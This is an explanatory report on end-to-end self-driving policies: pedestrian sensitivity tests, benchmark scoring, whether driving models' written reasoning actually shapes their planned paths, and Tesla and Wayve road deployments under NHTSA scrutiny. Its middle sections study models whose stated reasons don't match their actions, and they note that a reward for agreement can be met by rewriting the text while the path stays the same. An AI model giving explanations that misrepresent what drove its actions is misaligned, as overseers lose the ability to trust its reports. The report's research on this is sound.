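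This may explain the lack of braking, but it doesn't fully excuse it, because an attentive driver going that fast would brake harder. A policy that treats high speed as a sign that the road is clear would instead keep going, however visible the pedestrian is, which is the kind of causal confusion described earlier.

SimLingo trained in a simulator, which can explain its own results but not those of the other systems, none of which scored above 0.10 on hazard sensitivity. LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 learned from NAVSIM's data, so the nuScenes frames were also unfamiliar to them. But their training suited the 246 Singapore scenes, and AutoVLA had trained on both nuScenes and NAVSIM data.

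Traces of the edits could distort the result in either direction. *SparseWAM* (2026), which edits NAVSIM frames similarly, warns that such edits can fail silently by leaving part of the target visible or changing the road, so two people inspected every image. A pedestrian still partly visible would make $F$ too small. But the detector found a pedestrian in only 8.5 per cent of the edited frames, far too few to explain 772 failures out of 787.

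An odd-looking patch of background would have the opposite effect, moving the plan when nothing relevant had changed. *What Do They See?* (2026) prefers realistic filling to blacked-out shapes for this reason. When Yang's team pasted background patches onto empty road, the plans moved 5 to 17 per cent as far as when the pedestrian was removed. The patches therefore probably made the policies look slightly more responsive than they are.

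### What leaderboards reward

A policy can rank highly on NAVSIM without responding to pedestrians. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives the benchmark's original score as

$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}$$

The policy plans once, from a real frame. A program then moves the car along that plan for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements. $NC$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. $DAC$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. $EP$ measures progress, $TTC$ measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap, and $C$ measures comfort.

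Suppose two policies each make 60 per cent of the possible progress, one because it yields to a pedestrian and the other because it always plans short paths. If nothing else goes wrong, both score $(5\times0.6+5+2)/12$, or 0.83. Removing the pedestrian from the camera image changes only the first policy's plan.

To keep blind policies from doing well, the developers removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. The score of that simple rule fell from 79 to 22 per cent. But in *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) found that a planner could still score well without seeing the traffic. They replaced the camera input of a planner called DrivoR with stored features from earlier drives through the same place. These features could show that there was a crossing ahead but not whether anybody was on it at the time. The planner scored 91.1, compared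 with 93.7 with its cameras and 94.8 for human drivers. In most of the stops they examined at crossings and red lights, the car's initial speed and acceleration already showed that the driver was braking.

NAVSIM's extended score adds checks such as whether the car obeys traffic lights, drives in the right direction and keeps to its lane. It also drops a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule, as Wang and colleagues note in their study of open-loop scores. Yang's team calculated the extended score for their six policies. AutoVLA came first across 783 Singapore scenes but fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby. Rules about staying on the correct parts of the road accounted for 95 per cent of the spread in the overall scores.

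Waymo's dataset of rare situations relies on human judgement instead. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, collected 4,021 short recordings of events such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control, which they estimate make up less than 0.03 per cent of driving. For each rated event, trained raters chose a critical moment and marked three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. They took off two points for danger, illegality or a late reaction, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A policy's plan earns

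$$s\times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)}$$

where $s$ is the mark of a rated path and $d$ is the plan's distance from it divided by a tolerance. At higher speeds, the tolerance after three seconds is 4 metres forwards or backwards and 1 metre sideways. The scoring program uses the best result among the three paths, averages the values at three and five seconds, and never gives less than 4.

These ratings improve on NAVSIM's formula because raters can mark down a late reaction and approve a swerve partly off the road to avoid a falling scooter, which NAVSIM would score as zero. But Xu and colleagues told raters to choose a moment when the recorded car had already begun to act, so the data that policies receive on the car's recent movements can reveal the right response. AutoVLA, which had a hazard sensitivity of 0.02 in Yang's test, scored 7.56 out of 10 on these ratings, compared with 7.99 for the best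 of the methods that Xu and colleagues describe.

### Earlier deletions and closed-loop driving

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had obtained a more favourable result by deleting road users. They asked five people per scene to mark every road user who might influence a Waymo car's driving. They then deleted road users from the list of tracked objects, without editing any pixels, and had several forecasting models predict the car's path. Deleting everyone the labellers considered irrelevant changed the models' prediction error by an average of 25 to 38 per cent, although the correct path was the same. But deleting relevant road users changed the error by 0.145 metres, compared with 0.051 metres for deleting the same number of irrelevant ones.

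The models were thus almost three times as sensitive to the relevant road users as to the others. Distance may explain part of this difference, because the relevant road users were much closer on average, and deleting distant ones usually had less effect. The measure also doesn't show whether a prediction moved away from anyone. And the models received exact positions, whereas a camera-based policy must first find the pedestrian in the image.

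The problem seems to involve more than finding things in the image. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) edited traffic lights and stop signs in the images of a driving policy with one camera and no text. Some of the policy's internal features responded systematically to the edits, and strengthening individual features changed the planned braking and turning. A network can evidently carry information about lights and signs as far as its planning stage, but this does not establish that a pedestrian will change the plan enough for the car to stay clear.

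Closed-loop tests would show whether a policy that ignores a pedestrian in one plan reacts in the next, a fraction of a second later. In *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues added pedestrians who behave dangerously to 88 reconstructed street scenes, and the average driving score of seven end-to-end models fell from 88.8 to 47.4. This fits Yang's result, but sudden crossings are hard for any driver, so the fall doesn't prove that the models overlooked any pedestrians. Developers also can't assume that repeated planning will correct a poor plan. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between open-loop scores and closed-loop driving for planners that generate paths by diffusion, the technique behind DiffusionDrive.

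*Driving on Memory* reports the clearest results in the other direction. In closed-loop safety tests with artificially inserted road users, DrivoR scored 53.8 with its cameras and 28.1 with only its memory of the place. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA, it completed 30.5 per cent of routes without an infraction when it used its cameras and 9.5 per cent when it drove from memory. DrivoR clearly uses its cameras to deal with other road users, but it was not among Yang's six policies, and losing sight of all current traffic is a much bigger change than losing one pedestrian.

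SimLingo, which showed no useful response to pedestrians in Yang's photographs, completes 66.8 per cent of the same routes. It could hardly do that without reacting to traffic, at least in the simulator where it learned to drive. Its problem may be that it can't apply this skill to real images.

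## Driving models that state their reasons

Yang's team examined only the paths that the VLA models planned, but such models can also generate a reasoning trace, which is text about the scene and the model's decision that is produced before the trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, may write that it is nudging right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of its lane. Anybody can read a reasoning trace, but it may not show what the driving system responds to, because a model can write a sensible sentence about a truck and plan its path from something else.

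### From images to a sentence to a path

NVIDIA has released two versions of its model, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, each with about ten billion parameters. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. A vision-language model receives the camera images and writes one sentence, token by token. For each token, it stores a set of numbers that later steps can look up. A separate planner then refines random noise into a trajectory over several rounds, using the image features and the numbers stored for the sentence.

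In symbols, the model produces a trace $c$ and then a trajectory $a$:

$$c\sim p_\theta(c\mid x),\qquad a\sim p_\theta(a\mid c,x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as the images and the car's recent motion, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The formula allows the trajectory to depend on the trace but doesn't require it to, since a model that plans from $x$ alone also fits. So training determines how much the trace affects the trajectory.

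NVIDIA calls the sentence a chain of causation, an explanation that links the decision to its causes. The model learned to write these explanations partly from people's explanations of driving videos. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-Drive* that the people wrote theirs after seeing what the car did.

NVIDIA's researchers also used reinforcement learning. According to *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), the reward had separate parts for the quality of the reasoning, the agreement between the trace and the trajectory, and the trajectory itself. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the trajectories became less accurate. The reward for agreement was meant to prevent this. NVIDIA reports that it has measured how well text and action agree, but Nguyen's team notes that the company hasn't published its method.

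Two other models connect text and path differently. AutoVLA writes its reasoning trace and then continues the same sequence with tokens that stand for physical movements. ORION first answers three questions, about the scene, the important objects and the right action. It then processes the images and its answers again, and a planner derives the path from the resulting internal numbers.

### Plausible reasons and real ones

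Suppose a model slows down at a crossing and writes that it is slowing for a woman who is about to cross. This reason is plausible, but the model may be slowing for the stripes on the road. Even if it is slowing for the woman, it may be choosing its path directly from the camera images, and the sentence about her may have no effect on that choice.

Testers could tell these possibilities apart by changing the images and the sentence independently. The table shows how far three imaginary models would plan to travel in the next three seconds.

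| Images | Inserted sentence | Plans from the sentence | Plans from the images | Slows for every crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman visible | Mentions her | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Woman visible | Describes a clear road | 24 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Woman removed | Mentions her | 10 m | 24 m | 10 m |
| Woman removed | Describes a clear road | 24 m | 24 m | 10 m |

If the models describe the scene accurately, only the top and bottom rows occur in ordinary driving, and in those rows the model that plans from the sentence behaves exactly like the one that plans from the images. The sentence about the woman correctly explains why the model that plans from the images slows, although deleting the sentence would not change how that model drives. The same sentence gives the wrong reason for the model that slows at every crossing.

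Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Editing the sentence tests whether the text influences the car's path, and removing the woman from the scene tests whether her presence does.

### Editing the sentence

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the traces that four models had written for driving scenes, then had each model plan again with the same images, motion data and random seed. In some runs they deleted the text or replaced it with a row of dots. In others they changed the decision by inserting one from another scene, having a language model rewrite it, or negating it with a fixed template. For example, a decision to stop for a pedestrian became a statement that the path was clear.

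A model might react to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each trace and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T=D(a_T,a_{\text{own}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},a_{\text{own}})$$

$D$ is the average distance between two planned paths, $a_{\text{own}}$ is the path planned with the model's own trace, and $a_T$ is the path planned with the edited trace.

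For comparison, blanking the camera images moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average. Rewriting the decision moved the path 0.64 metres further than paraphrasing it did, or 19 per cent of the blanking effect. The table shows this percentage for every model and edit. The test used 799 scenes from DriveLM, which adds written annotations to nuScenes, and 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV recordings.

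| Model and data | Text deleted | Dots instead of text | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

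Removing the text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. They seem to depend on having some text in the usual place, and much less on its content. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the sentence has hardly more effect than paraphrasing it, while all three ways of changing the decision move the path.

Manalu and colleagues regard even 19 per cent as weak. That may be too harsh, because blanking the cameras shows how much a model relies on its images, not how far an edited sentence should move the path. Suppose the text changes from a half-metre nudge left to a half-metre nudge right. If the model follows the text exactly, the two paths end a metre apart. Their average separation is about half a metre, which is only 15 per cent of Alpamayo 1.5's blanking effect. The test also measures how far the path moved but not whether it moved in the direction the text described.

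### Saying left and going right

In a separate check of direction on unedited traces, the researchers selected scenes where the text described an upcoming move to the left or right and recorded which side the planned path ended on. AutoVLA went the stated way in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and in 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, both consistent with chance.

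The two models' results may differ partly because their text describes different kinds of move. Alpamayo's text often describes small nudges within a lane, and a car that nudges right on a road bending left may still end up to the left of where it started. AutoVLA's paths for "left" and "right" on DriveLM ended about 7 metres apart at the median, so many of them were probably turns. But Alpamayo 1.5's paths for "left" and "right" ended just 0.01 metres apart at the median. Bends should partly cancel out over 155 scenes, so such a small gap is hard to explain if the text usually described the path correctly.

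AutoVLA's high agreement doesn't mean that its text controls its path either. Rewriting the decision moved the path by only 8 to 10 per cent of the blanking effect, and negating it by about 1 per cent. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path.

In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, changing the model's text changes the car's path, even though the text often names the wrong side. This may be because the text mainly affects the car's speed.

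### Removing what the sentence mentions

Manalu's team also removed objects from the images, choosing ones named as reasons in the model's own trace, such as a truck. They erased each object from every camera view and frame, along with its shadows and reflections. They discarded edits that left a clue, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. The final set covered 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

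The models' new traces no longer mentioned the removed object, so the text depends on what the cameras show. But the planned path did not always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's first trace described nudging right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, its trace described nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same.

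The finding shows that a model can update its explanation without updating its plan. The researchers inspected every case but don't report how often this happened. The finding also suggests that relying on text would be risky in the pedestrian test described earlier, where the plans of Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA barely responded. A model could correctly stop mentioning a pedestrian who is no longer there but still plan the same path.

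### Telling a simulated car to stop

Nguyen's team measured direction as well as distance in the CARLA simulator. On an empty city street, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's sentence with one about stopping for a pedestrian in the lane. The distance that the model planned to cover in two seconds fell by 0.35 metres on average. A sentence about accelerating on a clear road increased it by 0.08 metres. When they reinserted the model's own sentence, the path did not change, so the method of insertion wasn't causing the changes.

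These small changes add up when the car carries out its plans. With a repeated sentence about a stationary car ahead, the simulated car travelled 20.1 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds, although the street was still empty. On a suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while writing about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the sentence about accelerating was inserted, it completed the route every time.

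ORION's response to inserted text had little to do with the text's meaning. Text about a pedestrian blocking the lane made it plan to go 0.19 metres further in three seconds, and text about a red light 0.22 metres further. A trace that ORION had written while braking shortened the planned path by 0.43 metres, but the same trace with its words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.42 metres. A version with every word replaced by "depicts", a word common in ORION's scene descriptions, shortened it by 0.82 metres.

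Comparing only ORION's text with its driving would have led to the opposite conclusion. The two agreed on whether to speed up, slow down or hold speed in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell as low as 13 per cent at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car. One reason is that Alpamayo brakes early and is already crawling while its text still describes slowing down. ORION's text and path probably agree because both depend on the same images.

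Images from CARLA resemble ORION's training data but not Alpamayo's, which came from real roads. Alpamayo may rely more on text when it processes the images poorly, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the effect sizes they measured for it as upper limits. They expect the effects to have the same direction on real roads. This is plausible, since Manalu's team also found that the text's meaning affects Alpamayo 1.5 on real recordings.

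### Why one benchmark found no influence

CausalDriveBench appears to contradict both studies. Chembu and colleagues took one nuScenes scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light, and replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace with five others. The replacements mentioned a pedestrian near the crossing, a light that had turned red, accelerating through the junction, turning left and turning right. The planned paths coincided, and the researchers concluded that the trace had no measurable influence.

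The difference in method explains much of the disagreement. Chembu's team judged the plotted paths of one scene by eye, while Manalu's team averaged measured distances over 349 events with three random seeds each. A car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 30 metres in three seconds, and a shift of half a metre is easy to miss on a plot showing that distance.

The influence of text may also vary between scenes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that changing the text moves the path by 2 metres in three scenes out of ten and not at all in the others. The average would be 0.6 metres, close to what Manalu's team measured, but a test on one randomly chosen scene would have a 70 per cent chance of finding no effect. At an open junction with a green light, the images also give the model strong reason to drive on.

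It is harder to explain why Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed close together even when Chembu's team hid both the images and the car's recent motion, leaving the trace as the only guidance. Either the planning part ignored the inserted text completely in this scene, or the text never reached it. The result supports the claim that the trace can be irrelevant in a particular scene, but not that Alpamayo 1.5 never uses it. The other two studies support a modest influence on average, which is not enough to treat any single trace as the explanation of a manoeuvre.

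### Questions about causes

Most of CausalDriveBench tests whether models can tell what matters in a scene from what is merely visible. For example, a car might pass a green light with a pedestrian beside the crossing and another car parked on the shoulder. The light is the reason the car is driving on. The pedestrian would matter if she stepped out, and the parked car doesn't matter. The benchmark has 7,285 questions of this sort about nuScenes scenes. A language model drafted them from human-corrected scene descriptions, and an independent check of 365 questions found three errors.

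Cosmos-Reason-2, a general vision-language model, did best of the 13 models, answering 70.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for random guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA built on a model of the same family, scored 36.9 per cent. Scores below chance are partly due to answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors. ORION, for example, got every multiple-choice question wrong, apparently for this reason.

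Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the planned paths (about −0.1). The researchers also asked the models to plan for a changed situation, such as a red light instead of the green one in the images. Alpamayo 1.5's path changed appropriately in 16.8 per cent of these cases and stayed essentially the same in 34.0 per cent.

This is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. The images still showed the original scene, so a car that follows a green light in the images over a sentence about a red one may be driving sensibly. The researchers also could not record what a human driver would have done in the changed situation, so they constructed the correct paths with the help of a language model.

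### Reasons that people supply

CARE-Drive tests whether a model responds to reasons that people give it, not whether the model's own stated reasons affect its actions. Suryana and colleagues tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which recommended an action but did not steer a car. In the basic scene, a car has followed a cyclist for 24 seconds on a road with a double solid line, and the opposite lane is empty. Overtaking is illegal, but most of the automated-driving experts the researchers rely on recommend it.

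The models made decisions both with and without a list of 13 considerations, including safety, obeying rules, efficiency, comfort and fairness. The list put avoiding physical harm first but did not include the experts' decision. Giving the models the list shifted their decisions significantly towards overtaking. The researchers also varied details such as the time until a collision with an oncoming car and whether another car was waiting behind, and the models responded to some of these more than others.

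People can therefore influence such a model's decision by giving it general reasons. But Suryana's team chose the model and prompt style that best matched the experts in the basic scene, so some of the agreement there comes from that choice. The models also received details such as speeds and distances as text instead of having to extract them from a camera image. A model may follow a written policy well even if its reasoning traces have little to do with how it plans a path.

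### Learning from reasons without using them

Training on explanations might improve a model's driving even if the finished model doesn't use the text. Learning to name a pedestrian, for example, could help the network develop better internal features for pedestrians, which the planner then uses directly. Alpamayo 1.5 drives about as well without its reasoning trace, which is consistent with this idea but also with the explanations having had no effect in training.

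A direct test requires training similar models with and without explanations, as Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) did in *More Than Meets the Eye*. They collected about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a set of real driving recordings, and had GPT-4.1 write an explanation for each. They then trained versions of one vision-language model on different parts of this data. The table gives each version's driving score over three seconds (higher is better).

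| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Writes reasons, all inputs | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Writes no reasons, all inputs | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Writes no reasons, no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Writes reasons, no speed, past motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Learning to write reasons made no useful difference to these scores. Changing the decision in the finished model's reasoning trace also made no useful difference, leaving the open-loop score at 92.39 and the closed-loop score at 92.17. In another test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote correct reasons for turning one way, such as left, but planned to go the other way.

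The last test is strong evidence that this model planned from the car's recent motion rather than from its stated reasons. The scores are weaker evidence that explanations can't help, because a version without images did just as well. The car's own motion is nearly enough to plan three seconds of mostly predictable driving, as it was on nuScenes. A test where seeing the road doesn't help can't show whether explanations help a model understand what it sees. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on scenes where a planner without cameras fails.

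### Explaining after the fact

Defenders of reasoning traces can also reply that people explain their driving after the fact. A driver who brakes for a child often starts braking before she can put the reason into words. Her explanation can be true even though it didn't cause her to brake.

A reasoning trace that doesn't influence the path could still help an engineer, provided it reliably identifies what did. The object-removal test partly supports this, since the models' text changed to reflect the edited images. But an after-the-fact explanation also has to fit the action, and the paths sometimes didn't match the revised text. Manalu's team didn't test human drivers in the same way, so we can't tell from the study whether people's explanations would match their driving any better.

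The way models learn to explain their driving is another reason for caution. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the explanations, and its input included the path the human driver went on to take. A model trained on such text learns which explanations suit a manoeuvre, but it may not learn to choose manoeuvres for those reasons.

### Rewarding agreement

Developers can try to strengthen the link between a model's stated reasons and its driving by rewarding the model when the two agree, as NVIDIA did. Differences between two Alpamayo versions suggest that this may work. According to Manalu's team, the released Alpamayo-R1 learned only from examples, while Alpamayo 1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning. Inserting a decision from another scene or negating the original one moved R1's path by 2 to 3 per cent of the blanking effect, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for 1.5. In the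 simulator, the sentence about a pedestrian shortened R1's planned path by 0.04 metres, about an eighth of its effect on 1.5.

Manalu's team describes the two versions as differing only in this last stage of training, but Nguyen's team reports that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data. If Nguyen's team is right, we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the reward. The reward also did not solve the problem with left and right, where 1.5 did no better than R1. Song's team found that reinforcement learning failed to connect reasons and plans. However, their reward covered positions, speeds and answer format, not agreement between text and path, so their result is only weak evidence about NVIDIA's approach.

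A model rewarded for agreement between its stated reasons and its planned path can earn the reward by changing its text to fit the path it would have planned anyway. The text would then describe the path more accurately without influencing it. To detect this, developers would need to edit the text during training, or at least in later tests, and check whether the path changes.

Such a reward may also narrow what a model can explain. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason-2 on Chembu's questions. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from the path, scored only 2.3 points below its own base model. Chembu's team suspects that NVIDIA's reward tied the text too closely to typical driving. But they base this on three models trained in different ways, and did not retrain any with a different reward.

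Giving the text more influence over driving is also dangerous when the text is wrong. Nguyen's team placed a pedestrian near the kerb in CARLA and repeatedly gave Alpamayo 1.5 the sentence about accelerating on a clear road. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three out of four when the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane. Without the inserted sentence, the car always stopped. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the sentence had no effect. A model whose text controls its driving therefore needs protection against its own mistakes, such as a check for missing or invented objects before the text reaches the planner.

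## Tesla and Wayve on public roads

Most of the models in the preceding experiments planned paths in recorded or simulated traffic. Tesla and Wayve use end-to-end policies to drive cars on public roads, and are more open than other companies about relying on them. Outsiders know these systems mainly through interviews, customers' videos and files from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

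### What the networks decide and who supervises them

Wayve's network chooses the car's speed and lane from sensor data, without following a map. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, said "None of this is hand-programmed" during a London ride that Mollman (2025) describes in *Telling Elon Musk ‘I told you so’ over Tesla’s autonomous-driving pivot*. Kendall doesn't rely on learning alone. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says developers must design the network's architecture for safety, and he mentions simulation and "safety licensing" as steps before a system goes on the road. Because these steps come before a drive, outsiders can't tell from them whether other software can overrule the network during one.

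Tesla calls its system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), an outside academic account, describes how version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network that turns camera images into control commands. Some software around the network still runs checks. For example, a "degradation detection" system is meant to detect when glare or dust blocks the cameras' view and warn the driver.

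According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, companies commonly train such policies by behaviour cloning and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards safety margins, smooth driving and fewer interventions from a supervisor. Rewarding fewer interventions also trains the network to drive in ways that supervisors tolerate. If supervisors rarely intervene when the car passes a school slightly too fast, this reward does not train the network to slow down. Before release, developers can run an open-loop test, which compares the new version's plans with fleet recordings.

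In customers' cars, the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for what the car does. Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. On 3 September 2026 the company added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. More than 40 entered service in Austin, each with an emergency button that stops the car and connects the passenger to an operator, according to Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích*. The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026) reported in October that some of the service's Model Y cars still had human monitors.

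Wayve's test cars in London still had a safety driver in late 2025. The driver never touched the wheel or pedals during the nearly hour-long ride described in Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future*. Nissan, the first carmaker to announce that it would use Wayve's software, plans to put it into a driver-assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. Mollman gives 2027 as the date.

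### From London to San Francisco, Stuttgart and Tokyo

Kendall regards Wayve's moves between countries as evidence that its network can handle things it has never seen. His main example is Tokyo, where journalists tried a Nissan fitted with Wayve's system in September 2025, four months after Wayve first drove in the city. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* covers the earlier moves.

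| Move | Side of the road | What the accounts report |
|---|---|---|
| London to San Francisco, end of 2024 | Changes from left to right | The network "quickly adapted" |
| Later, to Stuttgart | Right, as in San Francisco | Testing has expanded there |
| Later, to Tokyo | Left, as in London | Press drives after four months |

Four months of driving can produce very different amounts of data. One car driving an hour a day would collect about 120 hours of recordings, and 40 cars driving ten hours a day would collect 48,000. In his account of Tokyo, Kendall gives neither the hours of Japanese driving nor the number of times a safety driver had to intervene. Wayve also buys or borrows recordings from dashcams, commercial fleets and manufacturers in several countries, so its network may have been trained on footage of a country's streets before the company's own cars arrived. No outside body measured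 the quick adaptation that Wayve claims.

The moves also changed less than they might seem to. Only the first, from London to San Francisco, required the network to learn to drive on the other side of the road. It could already keep right when Wayve reached Stuttgart, and Japan drives on the left, as Britain does. Even learning to switch sides is easier for a network than for a person, because a developer can flip every London recording left to right, along with the path the car followed. The signs would be unreadable, but the network would get plenty of practice at keeping right.

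Driving in a new country tests a system's understanding when a familiar sight calls for a different action. In most of the United States, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it. In Britain, a red light forbids the equivalent left turn. A network that has learned only London driving would wait at every American red light, which is safe but unlike local driving. In Japan, drivers must normally stop before a railway crossing even if no train is coming. A network that has learned only British driving would cross without stopping, and it couldn't detect the change of country from the side of the road, because Japan also drives on the left. A headlight flash would be harder still to interpret, because its usual meaning varies by country. By contrast, Kendall told Autocar that the car can drive through any traffic light in Britain, Europe, Asia or North America,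 which is useful, but a green light means nearly the same thing in all of them.

A fair test would allow a driving system some local information, since nobody can deduce from first principles that Americans may turn right on red. But a British visitor can read the rule once and apply it that afternoon at junctions she has never seen, including those where a sign makes an exception. The amount of retraining a network needs therefore matters. If it needs thousands of hours of American driving, it may have learned the American pattern alongside the British one, just as a network trained only on American data would learn it. If a few examples are enough, it has probably learned something more general about what lights and turns are for.

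Wayve could measure this by counting mistakes separately at places where driving conventions differ from Britain's and places where they don't, first with no local data and then after 10, 100 and 1,000 hours. Good steering and smooth braking should carry over almost at once. The more useful measure is how many hours of local data the car needs before it turns on red where that is allowed and waits where a sign prohibits it. Training a second network from scratch on the same local data would show how much the British experience had helped.

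### Tesla's school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, even if it is on the other side of the road. School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* reports that Tesla's updates in 2025 and early 2026 improved FSD's detection of the bus's flashing lights and stop signs, and that users' videos show the cars stopping and waiting reliably. It also describes staged demonstrations by the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's software, in which a Model Y did not stop for a bus's signals and struck child-sized dummies.

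Both kinds of footage come from people who chose what to show, and the software versions may differ. Neither kind includes the scenes needed for comparison. A car behind a stationary school bus would stop anyway because the bus blocks its path. A clip of a car stopping for a school bus in the opposite lane is better evidence, since its own path is clear. The same scene with the bus's lights off and its stop sign folded away would be better still, because a competent car should then carry on slowly. A car that stops for every parked school bus has learned to identify the buses but not when it needs to stop for them.

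Ashok Elluswamy's clips of chickens and geese, described earlier, have the same weakness. A clip of a Tesla obeying a hand gesture would have it too, because the person making the gesture is often standing in the road.

### Red lights, wrong lanes and glare

NHTSA has opened several investigations into how FSD responds to the road. The first row below gives the count when the traffic violations investigation opened, and the second gives the count eight weeks later.

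| File | Vehicles (estimated) | Reports | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic violations, October 2025 | 2,882,566 | 58 incidents | 14, with 23 injuries and no deaths |
| Traffic violations, December 2025 | All US Teslas with FSD | 62 complaints, 14 crash-order reports, 4 media reports | No new total |
| Low visibility, March 2026 | 3,203,754 | Nine incidents | 9, one of them fatal |
| School zones, October 2026 | About 1,000 | Four incidents | None |

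The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), describes two main patterns. In one, cars went through red lights; these incidents include six crashes, four with injuries. In the other, cars moved into opposing lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to enter a road the wrong way despite the signs. A smaller group of reports involved cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a straight-only lane. Most of the reports are drivers' allegations. The 58 incidents among 2.9 million vehicles amount to about two per 100,000, but that rate is a poor measure of how often FSD makes these mistakes, since nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles the cars drove with FSD on or how many drivers corrected a mistake and never reported it.

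Some of the cars apparently stopped completely at the red light and then drove into the junction while it was still red. This is more informative than the totals, because a car that hadn't detected the light would probably not have stopped unless there was a stopped car in front. The car may then have mistaken a neighbouring lane's green arrow for its own signal. Or it may have responded to the cross-traffic stopping, which in recordings of human driving regularly happens just before the driver's own light turns green. Behaviour cloning encourages this kind of shortcut, which would work at nearly every junction but fail where the lights change in an unusual order.

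NHTSA suspected a repeatable fault because several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. The regulator understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, but the document doesn't describe the fix. Retraining on many junctions with a similar layout would improve the driving policy, but correcting the map at Joppa would not change it.

In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of what an outsider would need to tell these explanations apart. For every incident with a crash, Tesla must provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must cover how the system classified the signals and lane markings, whether that classification was accurate and whether it conflicted with map data, what movement the system planned, and what the driver did. These details would show whether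 a system that ran a red light misclassified it as green or classified it correctly and planned to go anyway, which would be a failure to use the cue.

Tesla has been slow to answer NHTSA. In January it asked for five more weeks because a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Most of these records may have nothing to do with a violation, although School Transportation News calls them "over 8,000 potential incidents". Tesla expected to check about 300 records a day and then analyse about ten incidents a week. NHTSA was still granting extensions on 20 March 2026. In October, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed the red-light and wrong-lane cases among the concerns regulators were reviewing.

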